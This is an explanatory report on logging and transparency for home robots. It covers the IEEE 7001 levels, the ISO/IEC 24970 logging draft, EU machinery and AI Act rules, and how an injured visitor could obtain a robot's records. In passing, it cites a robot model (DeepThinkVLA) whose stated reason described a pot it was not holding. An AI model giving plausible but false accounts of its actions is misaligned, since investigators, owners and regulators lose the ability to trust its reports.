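For the robot that tipped the kettle, a level 2 log would contain the owner's instruction and the elbow's movements. Level 3 would add "pick up the cup", and level 4 would add a reason. None of the levels in the paper mentions the model's version, its weights or the random noise. An investigator might therefore be unable to replay a robot's decision even if the robot reached level 5.

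### A teddy bear and a hospital vacuum

A company can use the levels to assess a finished product or to write a specification before designing one. Winfield and colleagues give a fictional example of each. The finished product is RoboTED, a teddy bear with cameras for eyes, a chatbot that runs in the cloud, and motorised limbs that let it shuffle and crawl. Its original design had no event log. Winfield and colleagues assume that the maker added one after an ethical risk assessment, a structured search for ways a product could harm people, including psychologically. The specification is for a cleaning robot for hospitals and care homes, planned by a vacuum maker called nextVac.

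| Group | RoboTED | nextVac's cleaning robot |
|---|---|---|
| Users | 1 and 2: a manual and an online visual guide | 1 and 2: a manual and an online visual guide |
| Public | 1: it announces that it is a robot | 1 and 2: lights and sounds show what it is doing, and people can find out where its sensors are and what it stores |
| Certifiers | 2: a toy safety certificate and a description of how the maker validated the toy | 3: safety certification, similar descriptions and a simulation of the robot |
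| Investigators | 2: a data log | 3: a log that includes high-level decisions |
| Lawyers | 2: an ethical risk assessment | 4: quality certification, an ethical risk assessment, ethical governance, and audit trails for all three |

Separate scores for each group make weaknesses easy to find. RoboTED reaches only level 1 for the public, so a visiting child would learn that the bear is a robot but might not learn that its eyes are cameras.

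nextVac also has to justify stopping where it does. It leaves out a "why" function because the robot has few behaviours and signals them with lights and sounds. It doesn't log reasons because the robot has few behaviours and doesn't learn. Neither excuse would work for a humanoid that learns new chores. By the same reasoning, its maker should aim for levels 3 and 4 for users and at least level 4 for investigators.

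One part of nextVac's specification was unrealistic because Level 3 for investigators requires a log that follows an existing standard, and according to the same paper, no such standard existed for robots in general. The ethical black box draft, published the following year, was an attempt to supply one.

### NEO against the user levels

This informal assessment applies the user levels to 1X's NEO. It uses the launch announcement, order page, pre-order terms and privacy policy, along with press accounts of 1X's FAQ. Neither 1X nor IEEE has endorsed the assessment.

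For level 1, 1X would need a manual that explains how NEO behaves in different circumstances. A buyer can learn from 1X's published material which chores NEO is supposed to do from the first day, that an Expert needs approval to connect, and that the ear lights change colour during a session. But the material doesn't explain what NEO does if the connection drops while an Expert is making it carry something hot, or whether a child could approve a session by voice. The privacy policy doesn't cover the robot's cameras and microphones. None of these documents is a manual, so they don't show that NEO reaches level 1.

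They don't demonstrate level 2, 3 or 4 either. NEO responds to speech, so an owner could presumably ask it why it moved a glass. The answer would count towards level 3 only if it gave the actual cause.

On this evidence, NEO scores 0 for users. The score could change as soon as 1X publishes a manual, and buyers may get one with the robot. An ordinary vacuum with a decent manual would score 1, even though its owner has far less to understand.

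### Could a useless manual pass?

A system complies with the draft if it reaches level 1 for a single group. The maker of a humanoid robot could therefore claim to comply with IEEE 7001 by supplying a manual that no owner understands, even if the robot logs nothing.

Winfield and colleagues anticipate part of this objection. They say a bare claim of compliance is misleading and want makers to report a result for every group, which would reveal the missing log. They also say the levels a product needs should depend on an ethical risk assessment, so a manual alone wouldn't be enough for a dangerous robot. Under the draft's definition, a manual that isn't meaningful to owners doesn't count as transparency.

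This is a good reply if assessors apply the definition strictly, but the levels make it easy to apply it loosely. An assessor could confirm that a manual exists without finding out whether anyone understands it. In the RoboTED example, the evidence for level 1 is a description of the manual's contents, and the paper doesn't mention a test with parents.

Such a test would be cheap. The assessor could describe ten situations to 20 owners who have read the manual and 20 people who haven't, and ask them to predict what the robot would do in each. If the readers' predictions were no better than the others', the manual would fail. Logs need a similar trial, with investigators who have never seen the robot. The draft requires the kind of plotting tool the exoskeleton investigators asked for, but only at level 5.

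A clear but wrong explanation, like DeepThinkVLA's text about a pot it wasn't holding, would be harder to catch than an unreadable one. An assessor would have to test whether the stated reason affected the movement. The drafters discussed whether explanations could introduce errors that a plain log would not, and cite an experiment in which explanation tools made people overconfident in a model.

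They still think systems that learn are worth assessing, because a low score shows what is missing. That holds if people see the score, but IEEE 7001 is voluntary, and a maker that scores badly can keep the result to itself.

### Which events enter the log

ISO/IEC 24970 is an international standard for AI system logs. ISO/IEC's *Artificial intelligence* (2025) went out for a vote as a draft from November 2025 to February 2026. It had reached the final-draft stage by 5 June, according to Smith's *Two standards, one architecture* (2026). Catalogues describe its status differently. StandICT's website entry for ISO/IEC's *Artificial intelligence — AI system logging* lists it as a final draft. DIN's *Artificial intelligence* (2026) refers to "ISO/IEC 24970:2026" but lists the German version as a project. The European edition is due in June 2027. The details here come from the 2025 draft and may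 have changed.

VDE's *EU AI Act* (2025), a summary by the German electrical engineering association, groups the triggers for a log entry under three headings. With examples from the draft's list of contents, they are:

- **operation:** software errors, unusual inputs, possible attacks, and users' requests and their outcomes
- **automated monitoring:** signs of an attack, unwanted bias, inputs outside the system's intended domain, and model drift
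- **human oversight:** interventions by users or operators

Much of the required content concerns errors. An entry should give the error code, message, severity, impact and context. It should also record which operation failed, whether the system retried or used a fallback, whether it told the user, and how it recovered. Other fields include the time, the component and, where privacy permits, the user's identity.

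These categories suit software crashes better than physical accidents such as a spilled kettle. A robot can tip over a kettle without any software error, and a kitchen table is not an unusual input. The log might contain the request to clear the table, its outcome, and, if the robot treated it as an intervention, the owner's shout of "stop". It would contain the forearm hitting the kettle only if the maker had decided in advance to log unexpected contact.

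The draft leaves that decision to the maker, who must consider risk when choosing which events to detect and log, and must justify the criteria in the technical documentation. According to the introduction, developers can't fully know what they need to log until the system is running.

The draft is more helpful on remote control. It defines a *transfer of control* as a change in who or what controls the system and requires the documentation to specify any interaction with human controllers. A maker could use these terms to record when a remote operator takes over from the policy. The draft recommends timestamps but doesn't require them, although any timestamp must be accurate enough for the type of event.

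### No fixed format

The draft doesn't prescribe a structure for the log. An entry could be a set of named fields, a written note or a screenshot. An annex offers an optional sample data structure that makers can adapt.

This flexibility is reasonable for a standard that covers everything from chatbots to humanoids, but it makes logs hard to compare. One maker could save the torque in each joint every 20 milliseconds, and another could save a screenshot and the words "task failed". Both might comply if they had justified their choices by risk. The makers do have to document their data structures, so an investigator with the documentation could write software to convert one log into the format of another.

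The lack of a format also weakens level 3 of IEEE 7001. A maker might claim that level because its log follows ISO/IEC 24970, but a tool built for another level 3 robot might not be able to read the log.

### Who may read or delete it

According to VDE, a *governance scheme* determines who can read, write or delete logs. The ISO/IEC draft defines it as an officially adopted set of rules, which can come from a regulation, a standard, a guideline or even a social norm. If no law applies, the maker could presumably write its own rules.

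A third party can access the log only with the necessary permission. It must also guarantee to store the log securely, keep it confidential and delete it when it is no longer needed. The visitor burned by the kettle would probably count as a third party. She or her lawyer could give those guarantees, but she would still need someone else's permission.

VDE also says that only logs needed for regulatory or legal purposes should go into long-term storage. A European companion draft, CEN's *AI trustworthiness framework*, is stricter about serious harm. The draft, which went out for comment in May 2026, says that if a foreseeable harm is irreversible, the maker must keep logs until the harm can be identified and attributed. A scald can leave a permanent scar, so a robot that overwrote its logs after ten minutes would need a reliable way to save the relevant ones.

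The companion draft also counts an expected change that doesn't happen as an event. That would cover the robot's failure to call for help in the assisted-living scenario.

Both drafts support the logging duty for high-risk systems in the EU's AI Act. Whether a home robot is high-risk is a separate legal question, but even if it is, the companion draft serves households poorly. It defines traceability as the ability to reconstruct enough for an authority or the provider to verify that the system matched the version sold and stayed within its intended purpose. It also requires logs that help a "deployer" monitor the system, but its definition of a deployer excludes people who use a system for personal, non-professional purposes. A family using a robot at home would therefore not be a deployer, although a care home using the same robot could be.

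### Safety certificates and logs

A safety certificate doesn't show that a robot keeps a useful log. ISO 13482, which dates from 2014, covers the safety of personal care robots, and Winfield treats it as an example of the principle that products should do no harm. Seven years later, Winfield and colleagues could find no logging standard for robots in general, so ISO 13482 evidently doesn't set a common log format, though it could still call for some kind of record.

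The same caution applies to the revision of ISO 13482 and to UL 3300, a safety standard for consumer and service robots. A buyer who sees either on a label should ask the maker which clause, if any, requires a log or an explanation, and whether the owner can read it. IEEE 7001 also treats safety certification and logging separately. RoboTED's toy safety certificate counts towards its score for certifiers, but the bear gets its score for investigators only because the maker added a log.

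## EU safety law: which rules a home robot falls under

IEEE 7001 is voluntary, but a maker can't legally sell a robot in the European Union unless the robot meets the safety laws that cover it. Two of these laws deal with records and explanations. The AI Act, Regulation (EU) 2024/1689, places its heaviest duties, including automatic logging, on AI systems that count as *high-risk*. The Machinery Regulation, Regulation (EU) 2023/1230, sets safety requirements for machines with powered moving parts. From 20 January 2027, makers will have to design these machines to keep certain logs, and some of them to tell people what they are about to do. The logging duties in both laws probably won't apply to most robot vacuums, and they may not apply to some humanoids either.

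### What changed on 27 July 2026

Annex I of the AI Act lists other EU product laws, such as those on toys, lifts and machinery. If a product under a Section A law contains high-risk AI, its maker has to meet the AI Act's requirements directly. For Section B, the EU writes similar requirements into the product law instead. The European Union's *Digital Omnibus on AI* (2026), or Regulation (EU) 2026/1744, moved machinery from Section A to Section B when it came into force on 27 July 2026.

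For high-risk AI in machinery, little of the AI Act still applies: the rule that decides what is high-risk, a new article on testing in real-world conditions, and the closing articles, which mostly amend other laws. The European Commission must supply the missing requirements through *delegated acts*, rules that it adopts itself unless the European Parliament or the Council of member states objects. These will add to Annex III of the Machinery Regulation, which contains its safety requirements, and must reflect the AI Act's provisions on:

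- risk management, training data, documentation, logging, transparency, human oversight, accuracy and cybersecurity
- quality management
- how long makers keep logs
- monitoring products after sale and reporting serious incidents

The delegated acts must apply by 2 August 2028. Parliament and the Council have two months to object and can extend that by another two, so the Commission would have to finish them by early April 2028 to be sure of meeting the date. Makers might then see the final text only four months before they have to comply.

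The Digital Omnibus also postponed the AI Act's high-risk duties for products under Section A laws from 2 August 2027 to 2 August 2028. Even if machinery had stayed in Section A, these duties would not have applied to it until 2028.

### The records that machinery must keep

The Machinery Regulation already has some record-keeping duties of its own, which the Digital Omnibus left unchanged.

| Duty in Annex III | Machines it covers | How long | Who may ask |
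|---|---|---|---|
| Log interventions, and the versions of safety software uploaded after sale | All with control systems | Five years after the upload | A national authority that gives its reasons |
| Record data on the safety-related decisions of software safety systems | Those with "self-evolving" behaviour and varying autonomy | One year after collection | A national authority that gives its reasons |
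| Collect evidence of changes to the software or its configuration | All | No period given | Not specified |
| Identify the installed software that the machine needs to operate safely | All | At all times | Anyone, as the information must be easily accessible |
| Communicate planned actions, such as what the machine will do and why | Those with "self-evolving" behaviour and varying autonomy, where relevant | No record required | The machine's operators |

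The one-year record covers less than an accident investigator would want. The regulation defines a safety function as one that serves a protective measure, such as stopping an arm when a person comes too close, so choosing which cup to pick up doesn't count. In the kettle accident, the record might show that the safety software detected the visitor 60 cm away and let the arm continue. It wouldn't have to include the camera frames, the subtask "pick up the cup", or anything about why the forearm took that path. A robot built like π0.5, with no separate collision check, might have hardly any safety decisions to record, although its maker would then struggle to meet the regulation's other safety requirements.

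The five-year log has a similar gap, because it needn't list the learned policy's versions if the maker doesn't class the policy as safety software. The evidence of software changes should cover policy updates, but the regulation sets a retention period for that evidence only if it also belongs in the five-year log.

The regulation doesn't define an "intervention". The surrounding text is about people who connect to a machine or change its software, so a repair would count. A 1X Expert who drives NEO through a chore doesn't change its software, so 1X could argue that the session isn't an intervention. If a machine's control modes need different protective measures, the machine must have a selector that makes the current mode clear, but the regulation doesn't require a log of which mode was active.

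A bigger uncertainty is the meaning of "fully or partially self-evolving behaviour", which the regulation doesn't define. Suppose a maker retrains its model on recordings from homes and sends new weights every month. The maker could say that the robot never evolves by itself, because its weights stay fixed between updates. A regulator could reply that the robot's behaviour is meant to evolve and that the word "partially" covers such cases. The wording slightly favours the maker's reading. If that reading prevails, neither the one-year record requirement nor the duty to communicate planned actions would apply to most of today's VLAs.

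### "What it is going to do and why"

The duty to communicate planned actions is the closest the Machinery Regulation comes to requiring an explanation. This duty is in a section on ergonomics, which aims to reduce discomfort and stress for people who work with a machine. It covers only actions that the machine is about to take, so a robot that announced "I am going to pick up the cup because you asked me to clear the table" could comply. The owner couldn't use it to demand an explanation after a spill.

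Operators include anyone who installs, operates, cleans or moves the machine, so the owner is an operator, but the visitor at the table probably isn't. Under the regulation, she is an exposed person, and the duty to communicate planned actions doesn't mention exposed persons.

The communication has to be comprehensible, but the clause doesn't require the stated reason to be the real one. DeepThinkVLA's text, for example, is comprehensible even when it is wrong. A strict authority could argue that a false reason doesn't communicate why the machine will act. The maker could point to Annex III, which requires makers only to come as close as possible to an objective when the state of the art puts it out of reach. The experiments on π0.5 and OpenVLA would support the claim that nobody can yet extract faithful reasons from a VLA.

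### Authorities may ask for the logs, but owners may not

Both the five-year log and the one-year record exist "exclusively to demonstrate the conformity" of the machine when a national authority makes a reasoned request. The Machinery Regulation therefore gives owners, injured visitors and independent researchers no right to them. An authority may request them only to check whether the machine meets Annex III, not to decide who should pay for a burn.

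An owner who wants these records used would have to report the accident and persuade the authority to ask for them. If she takes 13 months, the maker may already have deleted its records of the safety decisions. The maker could also cite the word "exclusively" to refuse her request, though it could still keep a second log for other purposes. The safety law doesn't help her, but laws on data access and liability may.

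The restriction is defensible. It should keep the maker from using a robot's safety data for advertising, and a year of that data could reveal when people were at home and where they stood. But the law could have limited how the maker uses the data without denying access to the household it describes.

Besides logs, an authority can get any source code or programming logic in the technical documentation that it needs to check compliance. Makers have to keep this documentation for at least 10 years. But the regulation defines source code as software in a form that is "unambiguous and understandable to humans", and a model's several billion weights hardly fit that definition. An authority that wanted the weights would do better to rely on the maker's separate duty to provide all the information needed to demonstrate conformity.

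The maker must give owners clear instructions and, if they are non-professional users, essential safety information on paper. Where applicable, owners must be able to test the safety functions. They should also be able to see which safety-relevant software is installed. After an accident, they could photograph the version number before an update replaces it. These duties would help owners check the robot's condition, but not find out why it caused an accident, such as tipping over a kettle.

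### When a robot is not machinery

These duties apply only if the robot falls under the Machinery Regulation. Article 2 excludes household appliances intended for domestic use if they come under the Low Voltage Directive, a law on electrical safety, or the Radio Equipment Directive, which covers products that communicate by radio, including Wi-Fi.

A vacuum with Wi-Fi isn't machinery under the new regulation, because it is both a household appliance and radio equipment. The old Machinery Directive, which applies until 20 January 2027, excludes only appliances covered by the Low Voltage Directive, so adding Wi-Fi to an appliance could bring it back under machinery law. The new regulation removes that anomaly, but it also takes connected vacuums out of machinery law on the day the regulation's logging duties begin. A duty to collect evidence of software changes would have helped Narayanan,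 whose iLife A11 stopped working after something altered its start-up script, but the regulation's duty won't apply to vacuums like his.

The regulation doesn't define "household appliance", so it is much less clear whether a humanoid is one. 1X could plausibly call NEO, its "personal housekeeper", an appliance, and the Radio Equipment Directive would cover NEO because it has Wi-Fi.

However, the Machinery Regulation aims to protect consumers especially and has special rules for non-professional users, so lawmakers clearly expected it to cover some machines in homes. The exclusion for household appliances also does not cover electrically operated furniture, which therefore remains machinery. A humanoid that can fall over or pour boiling water is at least as dangerous as a motorised bed that can trap someone. The argument for treating home robots as machinery seems stronger, but neither reading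 is certain.

The intended place of use matters too. A humanoid designed for care homes isn't an appliance intended for domestic use, so the same hardware might have to keep logs in a care home but not in a private home.

Products placed on the EU market before 20 January 2027 can stay on sale under the old directive instead of the new regulation. NEO will probably arrive too late to qualify, because it will not be available outside the United States until 2027 at the earliest.

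### Two conditions for high-risk status

The AI Act would apply directly to a high-risk robot under the Radio Equipment Directive, because that directive is still in Section A. The European Commission's *Draft Commission guidelines on the classification of high-risk AI systems* (2026) explains the test for whether an AI system is high-risk. The Commission published the draft on 19 May 2026, before the Digital Omnibus became law. The law firm Addleshaw Goddard notes that such guidelines aren't binding and that only the EU's Court of Justice can interpret the AI Act authoritatively, although national authorities will probably follow them.

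An AI system in a product has to meet two conditions:

1. The AI system is a safety component of a product under one of the laws in Annex I, or is itself such a product.
2. That law requires a *third-party conformity assessment*, which means that an independent body, and not just the maker, checks the product before sale.

Household use is no exemption, but the European Commission expects many smart home appliances to fail at least one condition.

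An AI system can be a safety component because it is meant to prevent harm, or because its failure would endanger people. The draft's example is AI that makes a household gas appliance burn fuel more efficiently. Saving energy isn't a safety purpose, but the AI is a safety component if its failure could cause carbon monoxide, a fire or an explosion. AI that only schedules the heating isn't a safety component, because a failure would only leave the house cold or raise the bill.

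A vacuum's camera model is closer to the heating schedule, because the brush gets tangled if the model mistakes a cable for a shadow. Someone could trip over a vacuum or be hit by one falling down the stairs, but the European Commission requires more than a theoretical possibility of danger. A humanoid's policy is closer to the gas burner, because its purpose is convenience but its failure can scald someone. The Digital Omnibus confirms that AI for convenience or automation counts as a safety component if its failure would endanger health and safety, so the humanoid meets the first condition.

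The second condition is harder to meet. Under the Radio Equipment Directive, a maker can always assess the product's safety itself. If it doesn't follow the official standards, it may need an independent body to assess other requirements, such as use of the radio spectrum or, for some connected products, privacy and security. But under the Digital Omnibus, an assessment that is required only because of risks other than health and safety doesn't count towards this condition. So a Wi-Fi vacuum isn't high-risk, even if an independent body has to check how it protects video of the living room. A humanoid that counts as a household appliance wouldn't be high-risk either, even though it can carry boiling water.

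### A humanoid under the Machinery Regulation

If the humanoid is machinery, its maker can usually assess it themselves. One exception in the Machinery Regulation is machinery with built-in, self-evolving machine-learning systems that perform safety functions. An independent organisation called a *notified body* must assess those systems, but need not assess the rest of the machine.

Two hypothetical humanoids could use the same VLA to move their arms but be classified differently. The first also detects people and stops the arm with a learned model designed to keep learning from experience. That requires assessment by a notified body, so the robot contains high-risk AI. The second has fixed speed limits and a force sensor that cuts power to the arm. Its maker can assess it without a notified body, so its AI isn't high-risk, even though the VLA could tip over a kettle just as easily.

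The second design may well be safer, because a laboratory can test a fixed limit much more thoroughly than a learned one. The classification rule therefore gives makers a reasonable incentive to keep learned models out of safety functions. But then no notified body has to assess the model that decides where the arm goes, and the AI requirements that the Commission has to write don't apply to it.

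| Robot | Main product law | Independent safety assessment | High-risk? | Compulsory logs |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Wi-Fi vacuum | Radio Equipment Directive | Not required | No | None under these laws |
| Humanoid that counts as a household appliance | Radio Equipment Directive | Not required | No | None under these laws |
| Humanoid that counts as machinery, with fixed safety limits | Machinery Regulation | Not required | No | Five-year log, plus the one-year record if its behaviour is "self-evolving" |
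| Humanoid that counts as machinery, with self-evolving safety functions | Machinery Regulation | Required for the safety systems | Yes, from August 2028 | Both, plus whatever the Commission adds |

A robot can also become high-risk through the AI Act's list of sensitive uses. That list includes emotion recognition, so a companion robot that infers sadness from its owner's face could qualify regardless of which product law covers it. The duties for those uses start on 2 December 2027 and come directly from the AI Act. The AI Act could therefore govern a humanoid's emotion-recognition system while the Machinery Regulation governs its arm.

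### What four articles of the AI Act would give a household

Articles 12 and 13 of the AI Act apply only to high-risk AI. Article 12 requires a system to record events automatically throughout its life, so that people can identify risks and monitor how it operates. Article 19 requires makers to keep the logs they control for at least six months, while the Machinery Regulation requires records of safety decisions to be kept for a year. Authorities can request the logs, but Article 12 gives the family no right to read them.

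Article 13 requires instructions that cover the system's capabilities, limits and foreseeable risks. Where relevant, they must also explain how to collect and interpret the logs. But the instructions are for deployers, a term that excludes private households both here and in the European draft standard on logging. A household might still receive the same instructions with its robot.

Article 50, which has applied since 2 August 2026, covers robots whether or not they are classed as high-risk. Makers have to ensure that people know they are interacting with an AI system, unless this is obvious, as it usually will be with a humanoid in the home. It is harder to tell whether a person is operating NEO, and Article 50 doesn't require the robot to indicate when someone is.

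The move to Section B leaves Article 50 out of the articles that still apply to high-risk AI in machinery, and the Commission's delegated acts don't have to replace it. Read literally, the law would require a talking robot to identify itself as AI if it were low-risk, but not if it were high-risk. An authority could avoid this odd result by treating the speech software as a separate AI system from the part that makes the robot high-risk.

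Article 86 gives people a right to an explanation, but it wouldn't help the visitor with the burn. It applies when a deployer makes a decision based on the output of an AI system on the list of sensitive uses, and the decision has legal or similarly significant effects on someone. The person can then ask the deployer what role the AI played and what the main elements of the decision were. The kettle accident fails this test in three ways:

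- The owner was using the robot privately, so there was no deployer.
- Moving a cup isn't one of the sensitive uses.
- The owner didn't decide anything about the visitor on the basis of the robot's output.

Suppose instead that a care home moved a resident to a locked ward because a robot's emotion-recognition system had repeatedly classed her as agitated. She would have a much better claim to an explanation under Article 86, but that explanation would cover the care home's decision, not why the robot moved its arm.

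### Should machinery have moved?

The main argument for the change is that makers shouldn't have to prove the same thing twice. The Digital Omnibus cites possible overlaps between the two laws as the reason for moving machinery. The maker of a high-risk humanoid would have faced two definitions of a safety component and two logging duties with different retention periods. A single set of requirements is easier to follow, especially for a small company. Authorities that already inspect machines may also understand a robot's hazards better than a general AI regulator.

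But makers of Section A products don't necessarily need a second inspection, because the assessment under the product law already includes the AI Act's requirements. The Digital Omnibus itself describes these requirements as complementing product laws "without duplicating them", because they address risks specific to AI, such as unpredictable behaviour and a lack of transparency.

Critics can also argue that protection may arrive later. If machinery had stayed in Section A, the AI Act's requirements would have applied automatically on 2 August 2028. Now the requirements depend on the Commission finishing its delegated acts and on neither Parliament nor the Council blocking them. If the acts are late, neither the AI Act's own requirements nor those in the delegated acts will apply to high-risk machinery. The EU postponed the high-risk duties because standards and national authorities were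 delayed, so another delay is quite possible. Until the acts apply, machinery will still be subject to the logging duties that start in January 2027.

Protection may also be weaker. The new requirements have to be "consistent" with the AI Act's level of protection, which leaves the Commission some discretion. They will cover only health and safety, whereas the AI Act also protects fundamental rights. A robot that failed to notice people in wheelchairs would still be a safety problem, but one that needlessly recorded guests might not be, and the guests would then have to rely on data protection law.

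For home robots, the move probably matters less than either side suggests, because few of them would be high-risk in either section. The requirement for a third-party assessment excludes more of them than the move would. The Machinery Regulation lets the Commission add categories of machinery that always need a notified body, if they present a serious inherent risk and, for example, lack harmonised standards or involve technology whose risks are hard to assess. The Commission could plausibly add humanoids. It can't use this power for household appliances, so a humanoid that counts as one would remain excluded unless lawmakers changed the exclusion.

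## Who can obtain the records after an injury

The Machinery Regulation lets national authorities request a robot's safety logs but gives the people in the kitchen no such right. Owners have to use the Data Act, people the robot recorded can use data protection law, and anyone who sues can use product liability law. To see how these laws work together, suppose the kettle accident happens in Germany in spring 2027. The robot was made by an American company and went on sale in Germany that January. The water ruins the owner's private laptop and scalds the visitor's arm.

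### What the owner can request

The European Union's *Data Act* (2023) gives users of connected products, including anyone who owns or rents a home robot, access to the data that their use generates. The law has applied since 12 September 2025, as the European Commission's *Digital Omnibus* (2025) notes. Makers of robots that reach the market after 12 September 2026 must also design them so that users can easily get this data, directly from the robot where that is feasible.

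If the owner can't get the data directly, she can send the maker a simple electronic request. The maker must supply the data free, without undue delay, in a commonly used machine-readable format, and at the same quality as its own copy. The maker must also include the metadata she needs to interpret the data, such as timestamps. She may use the data for any lawful purpose, so she can give it to an accident investigator or a lawyer.

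Some owners won't have this right. The Data Act excludes prototypes, which could rule out robots in pilot homes. It also exempts most companies with fewer than 50 employees and no more than €10 million in turnover or assets, which may include some robotics start-ups.

### Raw data and inferred data

The right covers data that the maker designed to be retrievable from the robot, even if only the maker can retrieve it. This includes raw sensor readings and readings that software has processed just enough to make them understandable. But a recital, an introductory passage that helps courts interpret the law, excludes information that a company infers from the data using "proprietary, complex algorithms". A maker could argue its VLA fits that description, so the owner may not get much of what an investigator would want.

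| Record from the kettle accident | Can the owner obtain it under the Data Act? |
|---|---|
| Joint positions | Yes, if the robot stores or transmits them |
| Camera frames | Probably, although the maker might call them "content", which the law excludes |
| Motor commands | Probably, although the maker might call them the output of a proprietary algorithm |
| Subtask "pick up the cup" | Doubtful, because the model inferred it |
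| Record of a remote session | Probably, if the session counts as a related service |
| Model version number | Probably, as metadata |
| Activations | Almost certainly not |
| Model weights | No, because the owner's use didn't generate them |

Courts may read the law differently. The subtask would be the most frustrating omission, because it is short, readable and may have caused the movement. The owner could argue that it records an event, much like a status message, which the Data Act covers. She has a stronger case for the remote session, because related services include digital services that send a product commands affecting its behaviour.

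### Trade secrets and the visitor's face

The maker can't refuse a request just because the data contains trade secrets. It has to identify the secret data and try to agree with the owner on measures to keep it confidential. If they can't agree, or the owner breaks the agreement, the maker may withhold that data. In exceptional cases it may refuse even if the owner has taken the agreed measures, but only if it shows that disclosure is highly likely to cause it serious economic damage. It has to give its reasons in writing and notify a national authority. The owner can complain to that authority or go to court.

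A contract between the maker and the owner can also restrict access if sharing the data would undermine the robot's security and seriously endanger people. Given the DJI Romo flaw, a maker could reasonably withhold login credentials on these grounds, but it would have a weak case for withholding the robot's elbow angles.

The footage shows the visitor, and the Data Act doesn't itself give the maker a legal basis for sending her personal data to the owner. The maker could blur her or leave out the frames that show her. She would probably consent to the owner receiving the unedited footage, since she needs the same evidence, but she might refuse if she is also thinking of suing the owner.

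A Digital Omnibus proposal, COM(2025) 837, would amend the Data Act, but it isn't law yet. It is separate from the Digital Omnibus on AI, which moved machinery within the AI Act in July 2026. The Commission wants stronger safeguards against trade secrets leaking to countries outside the EU. Member states agreed on their position on 21 October 2026, according to the Council of the EU's *Digital rulebook* (2026). Under their text, a maker would disclose trade secrets only after it and the user had adopted all necessary confidentiality measures, according to the Society for Computers & Law's *EU Council backs simpler data protection, cookie and cyber reporting rules*. The Data Act already requires nearly the same, so most owners would notice little difference. Negotiations can't start until the European Parliament has its own position, according to The Brussels Times' *New EU data rules promise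 simpler compliance but raise privacy concerns*.

### What the visitor can request

The visitor neither owns nor rents the robot, so she has no rights as a user under the Data Act. But because the robot filmed her, the General Data Protection Regulation (GDPR), the EU's main law on personal data, lets her ask the *controller*, whoever decides why and how to process the data, for a copy of what it holds about her. The controller normally has to reply within a month, and the first copy is free. It also has to tell her how long it keeps the data and who has received it, which could reveal that a labelling contractor has her picture.

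She can make this request even if she plans to sue. In *FT v DW* (2023), the EU's Court of Justice ruled that a patient was entitled to a free first copy of his medical records even though he wanted them for a possible claim against his dentist.

The owner can probably refuse such a request, because the GDPR doesn't apply to what an individual does in a purely personal or household activity. Filming a kitchen so that a robot can clear the table seems to qualify. But in *Ryneš* (2014), the Court of Justice ruled that the exemption didn't cover a home security camera that also filmed the street. A robot that films a shared hallway could fall outside the exemption for the same reason, and a care home couldn't use it at all.

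The owner's exemption doesn't cover the maker, so the visitor's request should work if the recordings are on the maker's servers. If they are only on the robot's drive and only the owner can open them, the request may fail, because the owner is exempt and the maker doesn't have them. Local storage normally protects guests' privacy, but it could leave an injured guest dependent on the owner's goodwill or a court order.

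Even if her request succeeded, she would get only part of the record. She could expect the frames and sound in which she appears, and perhaps a log entry showing that the robot had detected a person. The Court of Justice interprets personal data broadly, so her lawyer could argue that the elbow angles also relate to her because the elbow's movement injured her, but that argument would be harder to win. Because she has no account, she would also have to give the maker the address, date and time of the accident so that it could find her in its data.

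The Digital Omnibus proposal would let controllers treat more requests as excessive. Lewis Silkin's *Digital Rulebook* (2026) gives the example of a person who sends many nearly identical requests solely to harm the company. One request about a burn would be far from excessive by that standard.

The visitor's most urgent right is to have the maker preserve the recording. Under the GDPR, she can require a controller to keep data it no longer needs if she needs it for a legal claim, but she must ask before the controller deletes it. A robot that keeps only the last ten minutes of video would overwrite the accident while she was still cooling the scald under running water, which standard first aid recommends doing for 20 minutes.

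### Taking the maker to court

The European Union's new Product Liability Directive, *Directive (EU) 2024/2853* (2024), lets anyone injured by a defective product claim compensation, including people who didn't buy it. The visitor can therefore claim for her burn. The owner can claim for her laptop but not for the robot. Both have to prove that the robot was defective and that the defect caused the damage, but not that the maker was careless.

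The directive applies to products placed on the market from 9 December 2026. A correction published in May 2026 changed the original wording, "after 9 December", to "after 8 December", but some law firms still give the old date. A robot that went on the market earlier stays under the 1985 rules, even if the accident happens in 2030.

The claimant can obtain evidence in four steps:

1. She files a claim and presents enough facts and evidence to make it plausible, such as photographs of the burn and the owner's account.
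2. The court orders the maker to disclose relevant evidence "at the defendant's disposal", within the limits of what is necessary and proportionate.
3. If the evidence includes trade secrets, the court can restrict who sees them. It can also order the maker to present the evidence in an understandable form.
4. If the maker doesn't disclose the evidence, the court presumes that the robot was defective.

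The owner's Data Act file could help the visitor with the first step. For example, a sudden lag in the elbow just before the spill would make it more plausible that the arm hit something. The court could then order disclosure of records that the Data Act doesn't cover, such as the subtask, the test results and perhaps the weights.

A court also presumes a defect if the claimant shows that an obvious malfunction during normal use caused the damage. Tipping a kettle onto a visitor while clearing a table would probably qualify. The maker might reply that the robot worked as designed and the owner shouldn't have left hot water on the table. Any fault by the owner could reduce her compensation for the laptop, but not the visitor's compensation from the maker.

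Another presumption fits learned policies particularly well. If proof is excessively difficult despite disclosure, especially because of technical or scientific complexity, the court presumes a defect, or its causal link to the damage, once the claimant shows that it is *likely*. The directive's recitals add that someone suing over an AI system needn't explain which of its features make proof so hard. A model that nobody can interpret is therefore less of an obstacle for the visitor, who could win compensation without anyone finding out why the arm took that path, than for an accident investigator.

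The maker can rebut any of these presumptions. A complete log and a successful replay might show that the policy was avoiding the kettle when somebody bumped the arm. This gives makers a reason to keep good records, although the same records could prove a defect.

The maker may also escape liability if scientific knowledge at the time couldn't have revealed the defect. This defence doesn't cover a defect that someone could have found but not explained. If a few hundred trials with cold water would have produced a spill, the maker could have found the defect without interpreting the network. The maker also remains liable for defects due to software under its control, including updates it sent after the sale.

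### Which countries have the new rules

EU directives generally work through national laws, and member states had until 9 December 2026 to pass theirs for the Product Liability Directive. Hungary, Croatia and Lithuania had finished by August, and twelve others had drafts, according to Reed Smith's *EU Product Liability Directive* (2026). Germany published its law on 27 October. Eversheds Sutherland's *Same Rules; Different Routes* (3 November 2026) lists only Hungary and Croatia as finished, but it seems out of date on Lithuania, whose parliament passed its law in June.

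At least four countries were therefore ready in time, and many others were not. Matheson's *The New EU Product Liability Directive* (2026) reported that Ireland hadn't published a draft as of 4 December, although its government said it would meet the deadline. Januschewsky's *Neue Produkthaftung* (2026) reported on the same day that Austria's government had not yet put a bill before parliament. Until a country passes its law, an injured person there generally can't rely directly on the directive against a company. Judges must interpret existing national law in line with the directive where they can, but that may not be enough to create a new presumption.

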